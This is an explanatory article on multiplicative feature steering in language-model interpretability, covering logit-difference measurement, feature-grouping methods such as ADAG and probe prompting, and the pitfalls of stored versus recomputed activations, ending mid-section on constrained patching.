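# Steering a language model by scaling groups of features, and reading the change in logit difference

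## What is scaled and what is measured

Multiplicative feature steering is a method in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal parts. A researcher picks a group of internal units in a language model, multiplies the activity of every unit by the same constant, and runs the model on a prompt. A constant of 0 switches the group off, 2 doubles its activity, and −1 flips its sign. The researcher then measures how much the model's preference between two possible answers changes. A large change is evidence that the group helps to produce the preference.

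A common test case is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The question never mentions Texas, so answering it seems to need two steps of recall: Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studied a fill-in version in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from Anthropic. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) turned it into a question for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta. The two answers to compare are Austin and Texas, because a model that completes only the first step will output Texas.

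### The residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens (words, fragments of words, special characters) and produces new tokens one at a time. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, every token position has its own vector, a list of several thousand numbers that the model updates layer by layer. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. It begins as an embedding, a vector that stands for the token itself. Each layer then adds two things to it: the output of an attention block, which moves information between positions, and the output of an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each position by itself. Arora and colleagues write the update at layer i as

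r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where r is the residual stream, a the attention output and m the MLP output. The residual stream is therefore a running sum. No layer erases what came before, and a layer can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its opposite. Scaling depends on this. An experimenter can enlarge or shrink one term of the sum and leave the other terms alone, at least until later layers react to the change.

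### Neurons and learned features

An MLP's output is also a sum, with one term for each neuron. Each MLP in Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons. At each token position, a neuron computes a single number, its activation, from the residual stream. The neuron's term in the sum is its activation times its output vector, so a neuron with activation 3 and output vector d adds 3d to the residual stream. The output vector is fixed after training, and only the activation depends on the prompt.

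Activations in Llama's MLPs can be negative, so Arora and colleagues include the sign in a neuron's label. For example, L23/N8079− means neuron 8079 in layer 23 when its activation is negative.

Neurons are often hard to interpret. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) gives the usual explanation, which is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, and a single neuron responds to a mixture of unrelated things. Many researchers therefore train a separate network that represents the model's activity in units that are easier to label. One such network, the sparse autoencoder, converts a vector from inside the model into a long list of activations, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the same vector from that list. A transcoder instead takes the MLP's input and approximates its output, so it stands in for the MLP's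 computation.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define the activations of a transcoder as

z = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc)

where x is the MLP's input, b_enc is a constant offset and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each row of the matrix W_enc belongs to one feature and determines how strongly that feature activates. A second matrix, W_dec, holds one column per feature, and this column is the feature's output vector (many papers call it the decoder vector). The transcoder scales each output vector by its feature's activation and adds up the results, just as the MLP does with its neurons. The training objective combines the error in the output with a penalty on activity, which keeps most features at zero on any given token.

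Ameisen and colleagues use a variant, the cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The feature has a separate output vector for each of these layers.

Learned features are easier to label than neurons, but they only approximate the model. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer research model with their largest cross-layer transcoder, the top next token matched the original model's on 50% of the test prompts. Neurons are parts of the model itself, so using them involves no approximation. They may also be easier to work with than their reputation suggests. On a test of subject–verb agreement, Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons accounted for almost all of Llama's preference for the correct verb form. Here, "feature" means either a neuron or a learned unit,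 since steering needs only an activation and an output vector.

### Logits and the logit difference

After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by one more matrix to get a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total over the vocabulary, so that the results add up to 1.

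p(Austin) = e^logit(Austin) ÷ (sum of e^logit(t) over every token t)

Adding 5 to every logit would leave all the probabilities as they were, so a single logit tells a researcher little. The gap between two logits does carry information:

logit difference = logit(Austin) − logit(Texas) = ln( p(Austin) ÷ p(Texas) )

On the Dallas question, the unsteered Llama model gives Austin a probability of 96.5%, according to *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that automates much of the earlier analysis. Texas gets about 1.6%, judging by several ablations that left Austin at exactly 96.5%. The ratio of the two probabilities is about 60, so Austin's logit is higher than Texas's by the natural logarithm of 60, or about 4.1. A difference of 0 would mean that the two answers were equally likely, and a negative difference would mean that Texas was more likely.

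Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise researchers to compute several measures, but trust the logit difference most when the measures disagree. Their main reason is that the residual stream is a running sum, so whatever a component adds to it also adds some amount to the logit difference, apart from the effect of a normalisation step before the final matrix. A component's effect on a probability depends far more on the probability's starting value than its effect on the logit difference does.

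### The experiment in one formula

Arora and colleagues define steering in a single line:

M^Steer(V, α)(x) = M(x; do v = α·v(x) for every v in V)

Here M is the model, x is the prompt, and V is the group, a set of features that seem to play the same role. The activation of feature v in an ordinary run on the prompt is v(x), and α is the multiplier. The word "do" comes from the theory of causal inference and means that the experimenter sets the value directly, regardless of what the earlier layers would have computed. The right-hand side therefore means running the model on x with every feature in the group held at α times its ordinary activation, while the rest of the model computes as usual. The same neuron at two token positions counts as two members of V, so a researcher can steer it at the word "Dallas" and leave it alone elsewhere.

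For a feature whose ordinary activation is 3, five common multipliers do the following.

| Multiplier α | New activation | What the feature adds to the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | twice its usual contribution |
| 1 | 3 | its usual contribution, so the model is unchanged |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | half its usual contribution |
| 0 | 0 | nothing (researchers call this ablation) |
| −1 | −3 | its usual contribution with the sign reversed |

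A group may have only one member. Arora and colleagues scaled the neuron L23/N8079− alone, with multipliers from 0 to 2, on 50 questions of the Dallas type. This changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most of them.

In a larger group, the same multiplier applies to every feature, so their proportions don't change. With α = 2, activations of 3 and 0.5 become 6 and 1. Because a feature at zero stays at zero, scaling can strengthen, weaken or reverse what the model is already doing on a prompt, but it cannot activate a feature that was inactive. Lindsey and colleagues needed a different operation to make Claude 3.5 Haiku answer "Sacramento" to the Dallas prompt. They suppressed the Texas features and then activated California features, which they had found by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas.

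### Why intervene at all

Researchers usually learn what a feature stands for by looking at the inputs that activate it most, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes for transcoders. A label found this way records a correlation. A feature that is active whenever Texas comes up might contribute to the answer, or it might be a by-product with no effect on the output.

The Dallas question shows that a correlation can suggest a mechanism without establishing it. *MicroLens* (2026) translates the residual stream at each layer of Gemma-3-4B, a 34-layer model from Google, into the words it most resembles. At the last token of the prompt, "Texas" appears at layer 23 and "Austin" only at layer 26. Two-step recall would produce that order, but the same order would appear if the model reached Austin by some direct association while Texas came up alongside. The second explanation is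 plausible because Lindsey and colleagues concluded that Claude 3.5 Haiku combines two-step reasoning with a shortcut on the same prompt.

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) found that neurons can be highly active yet have little effect on a model's answer. They looked for the neurons behind individual facts in BERT, an early language model from Google, using prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank. They selected one set of neurons by their estimated contribution to the correct answer and another by how active they were. Setting the first set to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, compared with 1.5% for the second. Many neurons in the second set were also among the most active for unrelated facts, which suggests that they helped process the sentence in general and had little to do with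 the particular fact.

An intervention tests the causal claim directly. In *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues set groups of neurons to zero, one at a time, on the Dallas question. Zeroing the group labelled "capital city first token" changes Llama's top answer to Texas, at 93.4%. Zeroing a group labelled "Iowa Cedar Rapids" lowers the probability of Austin only from 96.5% to 96.1%. Both groups had passed the same filter for importance, and only the intervention showed such a large difference between them.

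A sensible label does not guarantee an effect, either. In their earlier study, Arora and colleagues sorted 23 neurons from the Dallas question into six groups and steered each group with a multiplier between −4 and 4. Steering five of the groups changed the model's top answer. Steering the "state" group did not, although its neurons respond to the idea of a state and the question asks about one. It may still have shifted the scores by too little to change the top answer, and a logit difference would show that shift even though a count of changed answers would miss it.

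### Where the practice comes from

Group scaling grew out of ablation, in which a researcher sets activations to zero and looks for what breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda consider ablation imprecise, because a component may carry several kinds of information and zeroing it removes them all. In most situations they prefer activation patching, in which the researcher overwrites some activations with values saved from a second, similar prompt. For example, one might run "The Colosseum is in" with a few activations taken from "The Louvre is in" and measure how the logits of Rome and Paris change. Whatever the two prompts share stays the same, so the result concerns only the landmark. Scaling a feature lacks that control because it changes everything the feature contributes, relevant or not. In this respect it is closer to ablation than to patching.

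Additive steering vectors followed in work by Turner and colleagues (2023), Zou and colleagues (2023), and Rimsky and colleagues (2024). A researcher averages the model's internal states over each of two contrasting sets of prompts, subtracts one average from the other, and adds the resulting vector to the residual stream. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) uses this method to push a model towards or away from calling an external tool, with strengths of 4, 8 and 12. Papers on additive steering also write the strength as α, which can confuse readers. Setting α = 0 leaves the model unchanged in additive steering but is ablation in multiplicative steering, where α = 1 changes nothing.

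In 2021, Dai and colleagues scaled whole groups of neurons by a constant, using about four neurons per fact. They tried both setting the neurons to zero and doubling them, and doubling raised the probability of the correct answer by 31% on average. Scaling groups became a routine check with the circuit-tracing work that Anthropic published in March 2025. Ameisen and colleagues draw a graph of the features that seem to lead from a prompt to an answer and merge similar features into groups called supernodes. They treat the graph as a hypothesis because it describes the transcoder's approximation of the model. To test it, they multiply all the activations in a supernode by a constant, often −1, inside the original model and compare the result with the effect expected from the graph. Lindsey and colleagues applied the same test to Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the two 2026 studies by Arora and colleagues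 applied it to ordinary neurons instead of transcoder features.

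## Choosing which features go into a group

A single feature rarely represents a whole concept. When Ameisen and colleagues gave their 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completes as "NDAG", they found three features active on the word "Digital". Each responds to the word in different contexts or capitalisations. The researchers treat the three as one unit because only the initial D matters for the acronym and all three increase the activation of the same later features.

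Suppose three features each add 0.5 to a logit difference. Setting one to zero lowers the difference by only 0.5, which is easy to miss, because the other two still add 1.0. Setting all three to zero lowers it by 1.5.

Training a transcoder tends to produce features that each cover only part of a concept. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve, but found none. Each "say during" feature covered only some of the prompts, and the features became narrower as the transcoder grew. A researcher who scales one of these features is therefore testing only part of what the model uses to produce the word.

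### Members should push the same way

Ameisen and colleagues generally want the features in a group to promote one another and to affect later features with the same sign. The reason is arithmetic. If c₁, c₂ and so on are the members' contributions to the logit difference in the unsteered run, and later layers respond roughly in proportion, then

change in logit difference ≈ (α − 1) × (c₁ + c₂ + …)

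The multiplier acts only on the sum, so members with opposite signs cancel.

| Contributions of two members | Change at α = 0 | Change at α = 2 | Change at α = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 and +1 | −3 | +3 | −6 |
| +2 and −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +2 and −1.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −1 |

With effects of +2 and −2, no multiplier changes the logit difference, although each member has a sizable effect on its own. The last row is more misleading, because the experiment does show an effect in the expected direction, and a researcher could easily conclude that the group is weak.

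All features in a group must contribute to the logit difference with the same sign. For example, suppose one feature adds 3 to Austin's logit and 1 to Texas's, and another adds 1 to Austin's and 3 to Texas's. Both features raise both logits, but they contribute +2 and −2 to the difference (Austin's logit minus Texas's).

Grouping neurons only by what activates them is a problem in practice because it puts neurons with opposite effects in the same group. In their work on ADAG, Arora and colleagues often saw neurons that depend on the same words of the prompt but push the output in opposite directions.

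### Grouping by hand

Anthropic's circuit-tracing studies formed their groups by hand. Ameisen and colleagues chose the criterion to suit the claim they wanted to test, grouping features that activate in similar contexts, favour similar output tokens, or have similar connections in the graph. They also included features with mixed meanings if one of the meanings was relevant. For example, their "Michael Jordan" group includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to the name. They also tried automatic clustering, using the output vectors or the connections in the graph, but no method produced all the groupings they needed.

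Grouping features by hand takes one to two hours per prompt, according to estimates that later researchers cite. It probably also loses information, as Ameisen and colleagues concede. Because the grouping criterion changes with the claim, two careful people could draw different groups from the same graph. Three projects have since tried to replace the manual step. One compares features by their estimated causes and effects, another by their activity on extra prompts, and the third by written descriptions of them.

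### Grouping by causes and effects: ADAG

ADAG first discards most of the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For every neuron at every token position, it computes an attribution, which is the neuron's activation times the gradient of an output score. The gradient is how fast the score changes as the activation changes, so the product estimates how much the neuron contributes to the score. By default, the score is the sum of the five highest logits, and the attribution threshold for keeping a neuron is 0.5% of that sum.

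Each remaining neuron then has an attribution profile for each prompt, consisting of two lists of numbers:

input attribution to token i = embedding of token i × gradient of the neuron's activation with respect to that embedding

output contribution to logit j = the neuron's activation × gradient of logit j with respect to that activation

The input list estimates which words caused the neuron to activate, and the output list estimates which answers it raises or lowers. The usual evidence about a neuron is the texts that activate it most and the tokens its output vector directly promotes. Arora and colleagues prefer the two lists because that evidence describes only the neuron's immediate surroundings. In their sample of 128 neurons per layer, the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers.

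The next step compares neurons in pairs. The cosine similarity of two lists is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths as vectors. It is 1 when the lists are proportional, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are exact opposites. For each prompt, ADAG computes one similarity for the input lists (a) and another for the output lists (b), replaces negative values with zero, and takes the harmonic mean:

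similarity = 2ab ÷ (a + b)

The harmonic mean is high only if both numbers are high. Two neurons with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1 score 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. The algorithm applies the same-sign rule by setting the score to 0 if b is negative, however similar the inputs are. ADAG averages the scores over all prompts on which both neurons passed the threshold, and a pair that never passed it on the same prompt scores 0.

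The last step, spectral clustering, treats the scores as the strengths of links in a network and looks for sets of neurons with strong links inside and weak links outside. If A is the table of scores and D is a diagonal matrix holding each neuron's total, the algorithm forms the normalised Laplacian

L = I − D^(−1/2) · A · D^(−1/2)

where I is the identity matrix. The k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues give every neuron k coordinates, and neurons with strong links end up close together. An ordinary clustering method, k-means, then divides the points into k groups around k centres. The researcher has to choose k.

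Arora and colleagues compared nine versions of this procedure on the state-capital questions, each with 16 and 64 groups. The table gives six of them. Balance is the standard deviation of group size divided by the mean, so lower is better. The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when neurons are more similar to their own group than to the nearest other group. Opposing pairs are pairs of neurons within a group whose output contributions have opposite signs on every logit.

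| Method | Balance (16 / 64 groups) | Silhouette (16 / 64) | Opposing pairs (16 / 64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAG: harmonic mean, normalised Laplacian | 0.34 / 0.39 | 0.07 / 0.19 | 0.1% / 0.0% |
| Ordinary mean with negatives set to zero, normalised | 0.25 / 0.40 | −0.10 / 0.14 | 1.3% / 0.5% |
| Harmonic mean, unnormalised Laplacian | 1.91 / 3.05 | 0.09 / 0.20 | 1.3% / 11.7% |
| Ordinary mean with negatives set to zero, unnormalised | 1.79 / 2.04 | 0.09 / 0.27 | 0.5% / 5.2% |
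| k-means on the joined profiles | 2.97 / 4.16 | −0.06 / 0.02 | 14.4% / 10.3% |
| Ward clustering on the joined profiles | 3.28 / 5.18 | −0.08 / −0.05 | 14.6% / 12.4% |

The two methods at the bottom join each neuron's input and output lists into one list and cluster those directly. More than a tenth of the pairs inside their groups work against each other, and the group sizes are very uneven. Normalising the Laplacian accounts for much of the balance in group sizes. Without it, even the harmonic mean leaves 11.7% opposing pairs at 64 groups.

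ADAG's silhouette score of 0.19 is low, which means many neurons lie near the border between two groups. The opposing-pairs measure is also lenient, since it counts a pair only if the signs differ on every logit. The two features described earlier, with contributions of (3, 1) and (1, 3) to Austin and Texas, have an output similarity of 0.6. ADAG could well group them together, and they would then cancel in the logit difference but not count as an opposing pair. Anyone who uses ADAG's groups for a logit-difference experiment should therefore check each member's contribution to that difference.

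### Grouping by activity on extra prompts

Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, use Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google, and a public cross-layer transcoder with about 2.5 million features. They start from the attribution graph for one prompt, such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". A language model picks out the concepts involved and writes four or five probe prompts with a similar structure, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". Birardi and Paulo then record where each feature is most active in each probe.

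The probe prompts resolve ambiguities that a single prompt leaves. On the Dallas prompt, one layer-20 feature is active only on "is", so it could be mistaken for a detector of that word. On the probe prompts it is active on "is", "the" and "as", and its strongest activation, about 63, comes just before "capital". The method therefore labels it "Say (capital)".

Each feature gets its label from the first rule it fits in a fixed list. A feature that always peaks on the same content word is named after that word, such as "Texas". A feature in layer 7 or later that peaks on function words is named "Say" plus the nearby content word. Features with diffuse activity are labelled as relationship features, and most of the rest are labelled as detectors of a broader concept. Features with the same role and name form a group, unless their role or name varies too much between probes. On the Dallas graph,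 this sorted 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups.

These rules use only activations, so they don't enforce the same-sign requirement. For example, a feature that is active just before "Austin" but lowers the "Austin" logit would still join "Say (Austin)".

To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo tried to swap one answer for another. For a pair of states, they suppressed the source state's groups with a multiplier of −2 and added the output vectors of the target state's features at a default strength of 20. The swap succeeded if the model's continuation contained the target's capital. They did the same for book authors, company founders and painters' first names. One control used random features from outside the concept groups, matched in number and layer. Another used the most influential features in the graph, up to the same total influence as the concept groups.

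| Domain (pairs) | Concept groups, best variant | Concept groups, default setting | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states (2,450) | 72.8% | 31.4% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Books (90) | 77.8% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Products (132) | 41.7% | 23.5% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Paintings (90; 56 for the last column) | 18.9% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

Selection inflates the rates in the "best variant" column. For each pair, the researchers tried seven combinations of groups, tuned the strength after failures and kept the best result. The random control also had several tries, with three random sets and a tuned strength, but not seven combinations. The default column involves no such selection, and its rates are much lower, though still above the default rates for random features, which were 4.6% for states and at most 0.5% elsewhere. The 4.6% is inconsistent with the 0.7%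 in the table, since the best of several tries cannot do worse than a single one, but both are far below 31.4%. The evidence is strong for states and products and weak for paintings.

Selecting more groups often made steering less successful. On the state prompts, using the state and capital groups succeeded for 43.6% of pairs, and adding the city groups reduced this to 31.5%. On the book prompts, adding the character groups to the book and author groups cut the rate from 66.7% to 5.6%. Birardi and Paulo's explanation is that city and character features represent what the model has read, while the others represent what it should produce.

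Choosing too few features can also fail. In an attempt to make the model name Facebook's founder in place of another company's, only the full set of 67 target features worked. Scaling just the 1, 3, 5 or 10 most influential features never worked, even at ten times the default strength.

The researchers could compare automatic grouping with manual grouping for one target, because a public hand-made graph exists for the Dallas prompt. Using the hand-made groups as the target, they redirected the model to Austin from 38 of the 49 other states, compared with 40 using the automatic groups. Runs with the hand-made groups amplified only 4 features on average, compared with about 97 for the automatic groups, which suggests that many features in the automatic groups contribute little. When the researchers shuffled the labels on the hand-made groups, none of the redirections succeeded.

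### Grouping by a language model

The cheapest approach is to have a language model group the features based on their descriptions. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) did this with GPT-5 mini on transcoder features of Gemma-2-2B. GPT-5 mini first writes a short description of each feature from five texts that activate it and the tokens it raises or lowers most. It then proposes groups for the 50 most influential features, assigns the remaining features in batches of 50, and merges, renames or drops groups. Processing a graph of 40 to 80 features costs about five cents.

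The instructions include a version of the same-sign rule in words. Features that represent Texas, features that promote the word "Texas", and features that suppress the word must be kept in separate groups. The grouping is only as good as the feature descriptions, because the model isn't given any measured effects on the prompt in question.

Patel and colleagues tested the method on 100 questions like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about countries. In 97 cases it produced a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas. In two cases it missed the relevant features, and in the remaining one the graph contained none. Setting these groups to zero lowered the probability of the correct capital and doubling them raised it, so the groups affected the answer as well as having plausible names.

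A group can be coherent and easy to label without matching any step of the model's computation. In the paper's own check on about 200 addition prompts, the method produced 1,885 groups, but only 12 had names that referred to an arithmetic mechanism. Most of the names referred to a digit or symbol in the prompt. The groups still did well on a standard test of interpretability, in which a language model used a group's description to pick the true member out of ten candidates. It was right 87% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

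ADAG did better at finding such structure on two-digit addition in Llama, though the comparison is not clean because the models and features differ. One of its groups is active mainly when the sum is near 40 or 140, and another is for even sums. However, neither zeroing nor doubling any single group changed the top answer on the example tested. It makes sense that measured causes and effects would help here, because a feature for "sums near 42" responds to a relation between two numbers, and a few example texts may not reveal that relation.

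For a logit-difference experiment, ADAG's profiles are the best starting point of the three because they include an estimate of each feature's effect on the candidate answers. Using a language model to choose the features is reasonable for factual questions with an obvious intermediate step, as long as someone checks the signs afterwards.

### Choices to record

The attribution threshold determines which features can enter a group. Patel and colleagues used two cutoffs on cumulative influence. A cutoff of 0.4 left 40 to 80 features per graph, and 0.7 left about 585. The selection also depends on the score used to compute attributions. ADAG's default score is a sum of logits, so a feature that adds 1 to the Austin logit and subtracts 1 from the Texas logit has an attribution of zero if it doesn't change the other three logits. ADAG would discard this feature, although it contributes 2 to the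 logit difference. Computing attributions for the logit difference avoids this problem.

The number of groups is a matter of judgement. Arora and colleagues set it by hand, using 64 for capitals, 256 for addition and 20 for a set of prompts about medication. If there are too few groups, unrelated features end up together and their effects may cancel. If there are too many, one role splits across several groups, each with a small effect, which is the problem grouping was meant to solve.

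The record should also include the token positions where the features were scaled. Arora and colleagues scaled every neuron in a group at all positions on the medication prompts. Scaling the same neurons at a single word could give a different result.

It also matters whether the researcher chose the group on the same prompt used to test it. Attribution estimates the effect that steering measures, so a group picked for high attribution on the Dallas question is likely to affect the answer to that question. Supporting a claim about capitals in general requires testing on prompts not used to choose the group, where some of its features may be inactive or have another role. Birardi and Paulo found that 77% of the features that appeared in the graphs of two different states fell into the same group both times, compared with 48% for books.

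The record should also include every grouping the researcher tried. In an early version of their Dallas comparison, Birardi and Paulo divided the 200 most influential features by label, tested the subsets and kept the best one for each state. This control appeared to redirect the model from 82% of the states, compared with 2% when they used the same 200 features as one group.

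## Applying the multiplier inside the model

A steering experiment needs two runs of the model on the same prompt. During the first, unsteered run, the program saves the activation of every feature in the group. During the second run, it replaces each of those activations with α times the saved value and lets the model finish its computation. In pseudocode:

```
acts, base = run(model, prompt)            # unsteered run
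for f in group:                            # f = (layer, token position, feature)
    held[f] = alpha * acts[f]
steered = run(model, prompt, hold=held)    # steered run
change = (steered[A] - steered[B]) - (base[A] - base[B])
```

A and B are the two answer tokens. The variables `base` and `steered` contain the logits at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to produce its answer.

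For a neuron, the multiplier acts on the number that scales its output vector. Arora and colleagues read this number just before the MLP's last matrix, after the nonlinear function. Multiplying the neuron's input instead would not scale its output in proportion.

Running the code with α = 1 first is a useful check. The change in logit difference should then be zero apart from rounding, and any other result points to a bug.

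### What the multiplier adds to the residual stream

A feature with activation a and output vector d contributes a·d to the residual stream in the unsteered run and α·a·d in the steered run. The difference is (α − 1)·a·d. For several features that write to the same place,

change in residual stream = (α − 1) × (a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …)

Scaling a group by a multiplier α is the same as adding (α − 1) times the group's combined output vector. A multiplier of 0 subtracts that output once, 2 adds it once, and −1 subtracts it twice. If the group covers several layers or token positions, the formula applies separately at each of them.

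If a is zero, the change is zero for every α, so scaling cannot activate an inactive feature. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025) points out that neurons often have some activation even when they don't seem to be responding to anything. Scaling changes such a neuron's activation only slightly. For example, α = 4 raises an activation of 0.01 to 0.04.

The size of the change also depends on the feature's activation, so the same α can add different amounts on different prompts. Suppose a Texas feature has an activation of 2 on a question about Dallas and 6 on a question about Houston. Doubling it adds 2d on the Dallas question and 6d on the Houston question. If the logit difference changes three times as much on the Houston question, the model may be equally sensitive to the feature on both. For a single feature, dividing the change in logit difference by (α − 1)·a gives the effect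 per unit of activation, which is easier to compare across prompts.

### Scaling, clamping and adding

Researchers also steer by clamping, which sets an activation to a fixed value c, and by adding k·d, a fixed multiple of the output vector d. Scaling, clamping and adding a fixed vector can have the same effect on one prompt but different effects on another. The table shows how much of d each operation adds when α = 2, c = 6 and k = 3.

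| Ordinary activation on the prompt | Scaling by 2 | Clamping to 6 | Adding 3d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +6 | +3 |
| 3 | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| 6 | +6 | 0 | +3 |

Scaling changes a feature most where it is already most active, unlike clamping, which changes it most where it is least active. Because the change is proportional to the activation the model computed, scaling is the natural choice for measuring how much the model relies on a group on a particular prompt. Setting α = 1 also leaves activations unchanged on every prompt, whereas a clamp value that leaves them unchanged on one prompt will change them on another.

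Clamping suits experiments that introduce a concept the prompt doesn't contain, or that keep a concept at a steady level through a long text. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used clamping to make Gemma 2 9B write about chosen topics. They clamped one feature at a time, on every token, and tried values from 100 to 575. They chose a value for each feature separately because they did not expect one value to suit them all. They call this value α, so α = 100 in their paper sets the activation to 100 rather than multiplying it by 100.

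Adding a vector is useful when the researcher has a direction, such as a steering vector made from two contrasting sets of prompts, but no feature. It is also the simplest way to make the same change to the model's activations across many prompts.

Some experiments combine these operations. Hanna and colleagues repeated the swap from Texas to California on Gemma-2-2B, multiplying the Texas features by −4 and setting the California features to ten times "their original value". That value presumably came from the matching prompt about Oakland, since the California features would be zero on the Texas prompt and multiplying them would have no effect. The California half was therefore a clamp, although the paper describes it as a multiplication. Before the intervention, Austin had a probability of 44.1% and Sacramento was outside the top five, so below 3.6%. Afterwards, Sacramento's probability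 was 30.3% and Austin's was 8.7%. Austin's logit went from at least 2.5 above Sacramento's to about 1.2 below it. The experiment changed both groups at once, so it can't show how much each contributed to the shift.

### Stored or recomputed activations

The pseudocode multiplies activations saved from the unsteered run. A shorter program could skip the first run and multiply each activation as the steered run computes it. The two versions give the same result unless one feature in the group affects the activation of another.

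In this example, a group contains two features. Feature A, in layer 1, has an activation of 2. Feature B, in layer 2, has an activation of 1 plus A's activation, or 3. Each unit of A adds 0.5 to the logit difference directly, and each unit of B adds 1. In the unsteered run, the group contributes 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 4.

With α = 2 and stored activations, A becomes 4 and B becomes 6, so the contribution is 8. With recomputed activations, A becomes 4, but B is 1 + 4 = 5 before the program doubles it to 10. The contribution is 12 because the multiplier applies twice to the part of B that comes from A.

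| α | A and B, stored | Contribution | A and B, recomputed | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 and 6 | 8 | 4 and 10 | 12 |
| 1 | 2 and 3 | 4 | 2 and 3 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1 and 1.5 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −2 and −3 | −4 | −2 and 1 | 0 |

Stored activations give a straight line, 4α. Recomputed activations give 2α + 2α², and a chain of three members would add a term in α³. The last row is the most troublesome because flipping the sign of A makes B compute −1, and the second flip turns this into +1, so B supports the answer that the experimenter meant to suppress. If B were a transcoder feature, ReLU would replace the −1 with zero, and the contribution would be −1. Ablation avoids this problem either way because it multiplies by zero.

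Steering one member of a group often changes the activations of others, since Ameisen and colleagues deliberately group features that promote one another. In Arora and colleagues' work on the Dallas question, the "say a capital" group has neurons in layers 17, 21 and 23, so the earlier ones can affect the later ones. They define steering as scaling the original activations, which means applying the multiplier to stored values. This is the better default for measuring a logit difference, because α then has the same meaning for every member.

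The example also shows that adding up attributions can mispredict the effect of a group. A's attribution is 2 × (0.5 + 1) = 3, because each unit of A also raises B by one unit. B's attribution is also 3. The sum is 6, but setting both features to zero lowers the logit difference by only 4, because the sum counts the route from A through B twice. Arora and colleagues' scores for individual neurons include such indirect routes. Predicting the result of a stored-activation experiment therefore requires summing contributions that exclude routes through other members of the group.

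Stored activations are harder to use when the model generates a long text, because the steered model soon produces words that the unsteered model did not, and those words have no saved activations. The program must then recompute the activations or clamp them. Measuring the logit difference at the end of a fixed prompt avoids this problem.

### The reconstruction error of learned features

Because learned features only approximate the model, replacing the model's own vector with an edited approximation changes the model in two ways: by the multiplier and by the approximation error. Jørgensen and Hansen separate the two with a standard correction. Let x be the model's own vector, z the feature activations and x̂(z) the autoencoder's reconstruction of x. They compute

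e = x − x̂(z)

x_steered = x̂(z′) + e

where z′ is the list of activations after the edit. The reconstruction is a weighted sum of output vectors, so when the edit multiplies feature f by α, everything else cancels:

x_steered = x + (α − 1)·z_f·d_f

This is the same addition as for a neuron, so a program can keep the model's vector and add the difference to it. The same holds for a transcoder, where x is the MLP's output.

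Leaving out the error term e would be a serious mistake, because the output would then change even at α = 1, and a researcher could attribute that change to the group. The average normalised reconstruction error of Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoders was about 11.5% for their 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Keeping e constant can also make the experiment understate how much the model relies on a concept. The error contains whatever the features failed to capture, which may include part of the concept. Setting every known Texas feature to zero, for example, leaves any information about Texas that is in the error. In extreme cases there are almost no features to scale. When Ameisen and colleagues traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal of a malware request written in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. The problem is not confined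 to odd prompts. *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath et al., 2025) reports that error terms often make it impossible to trace the important parts of a computation. Neurons avoid the problem, which is a good reason to prefer them for this kind of experiment when they are interpretable enough.

### Features that write to many layers

Ameisen and colleagues warn that applying (α − 1)·a·d at every layer a cross-layer transcoder feature writes to during a single run can count the feature's effect twice.

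Suppose the transcoder assigns a feature 2 units of the MLP output at layer 2 and 4 units at layer 3. In the original model, 3 of those 4 units arise because the layer-3 MLP responds to what layer 2 wrote. Setting the feature to zero should remove 6 units in total. If the program subtracts 2 units at layer 2, the layer-3 MLP lowers its own output by 3. The program then subtracts the full 4 units at layer 3, so the total drop is 9.

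Their solution is constrained patching. The program takes the MLP outputs from the unsteered run, applies the edit to each layer in a chosen range, and holds the MLPs in that range at the resulting values:

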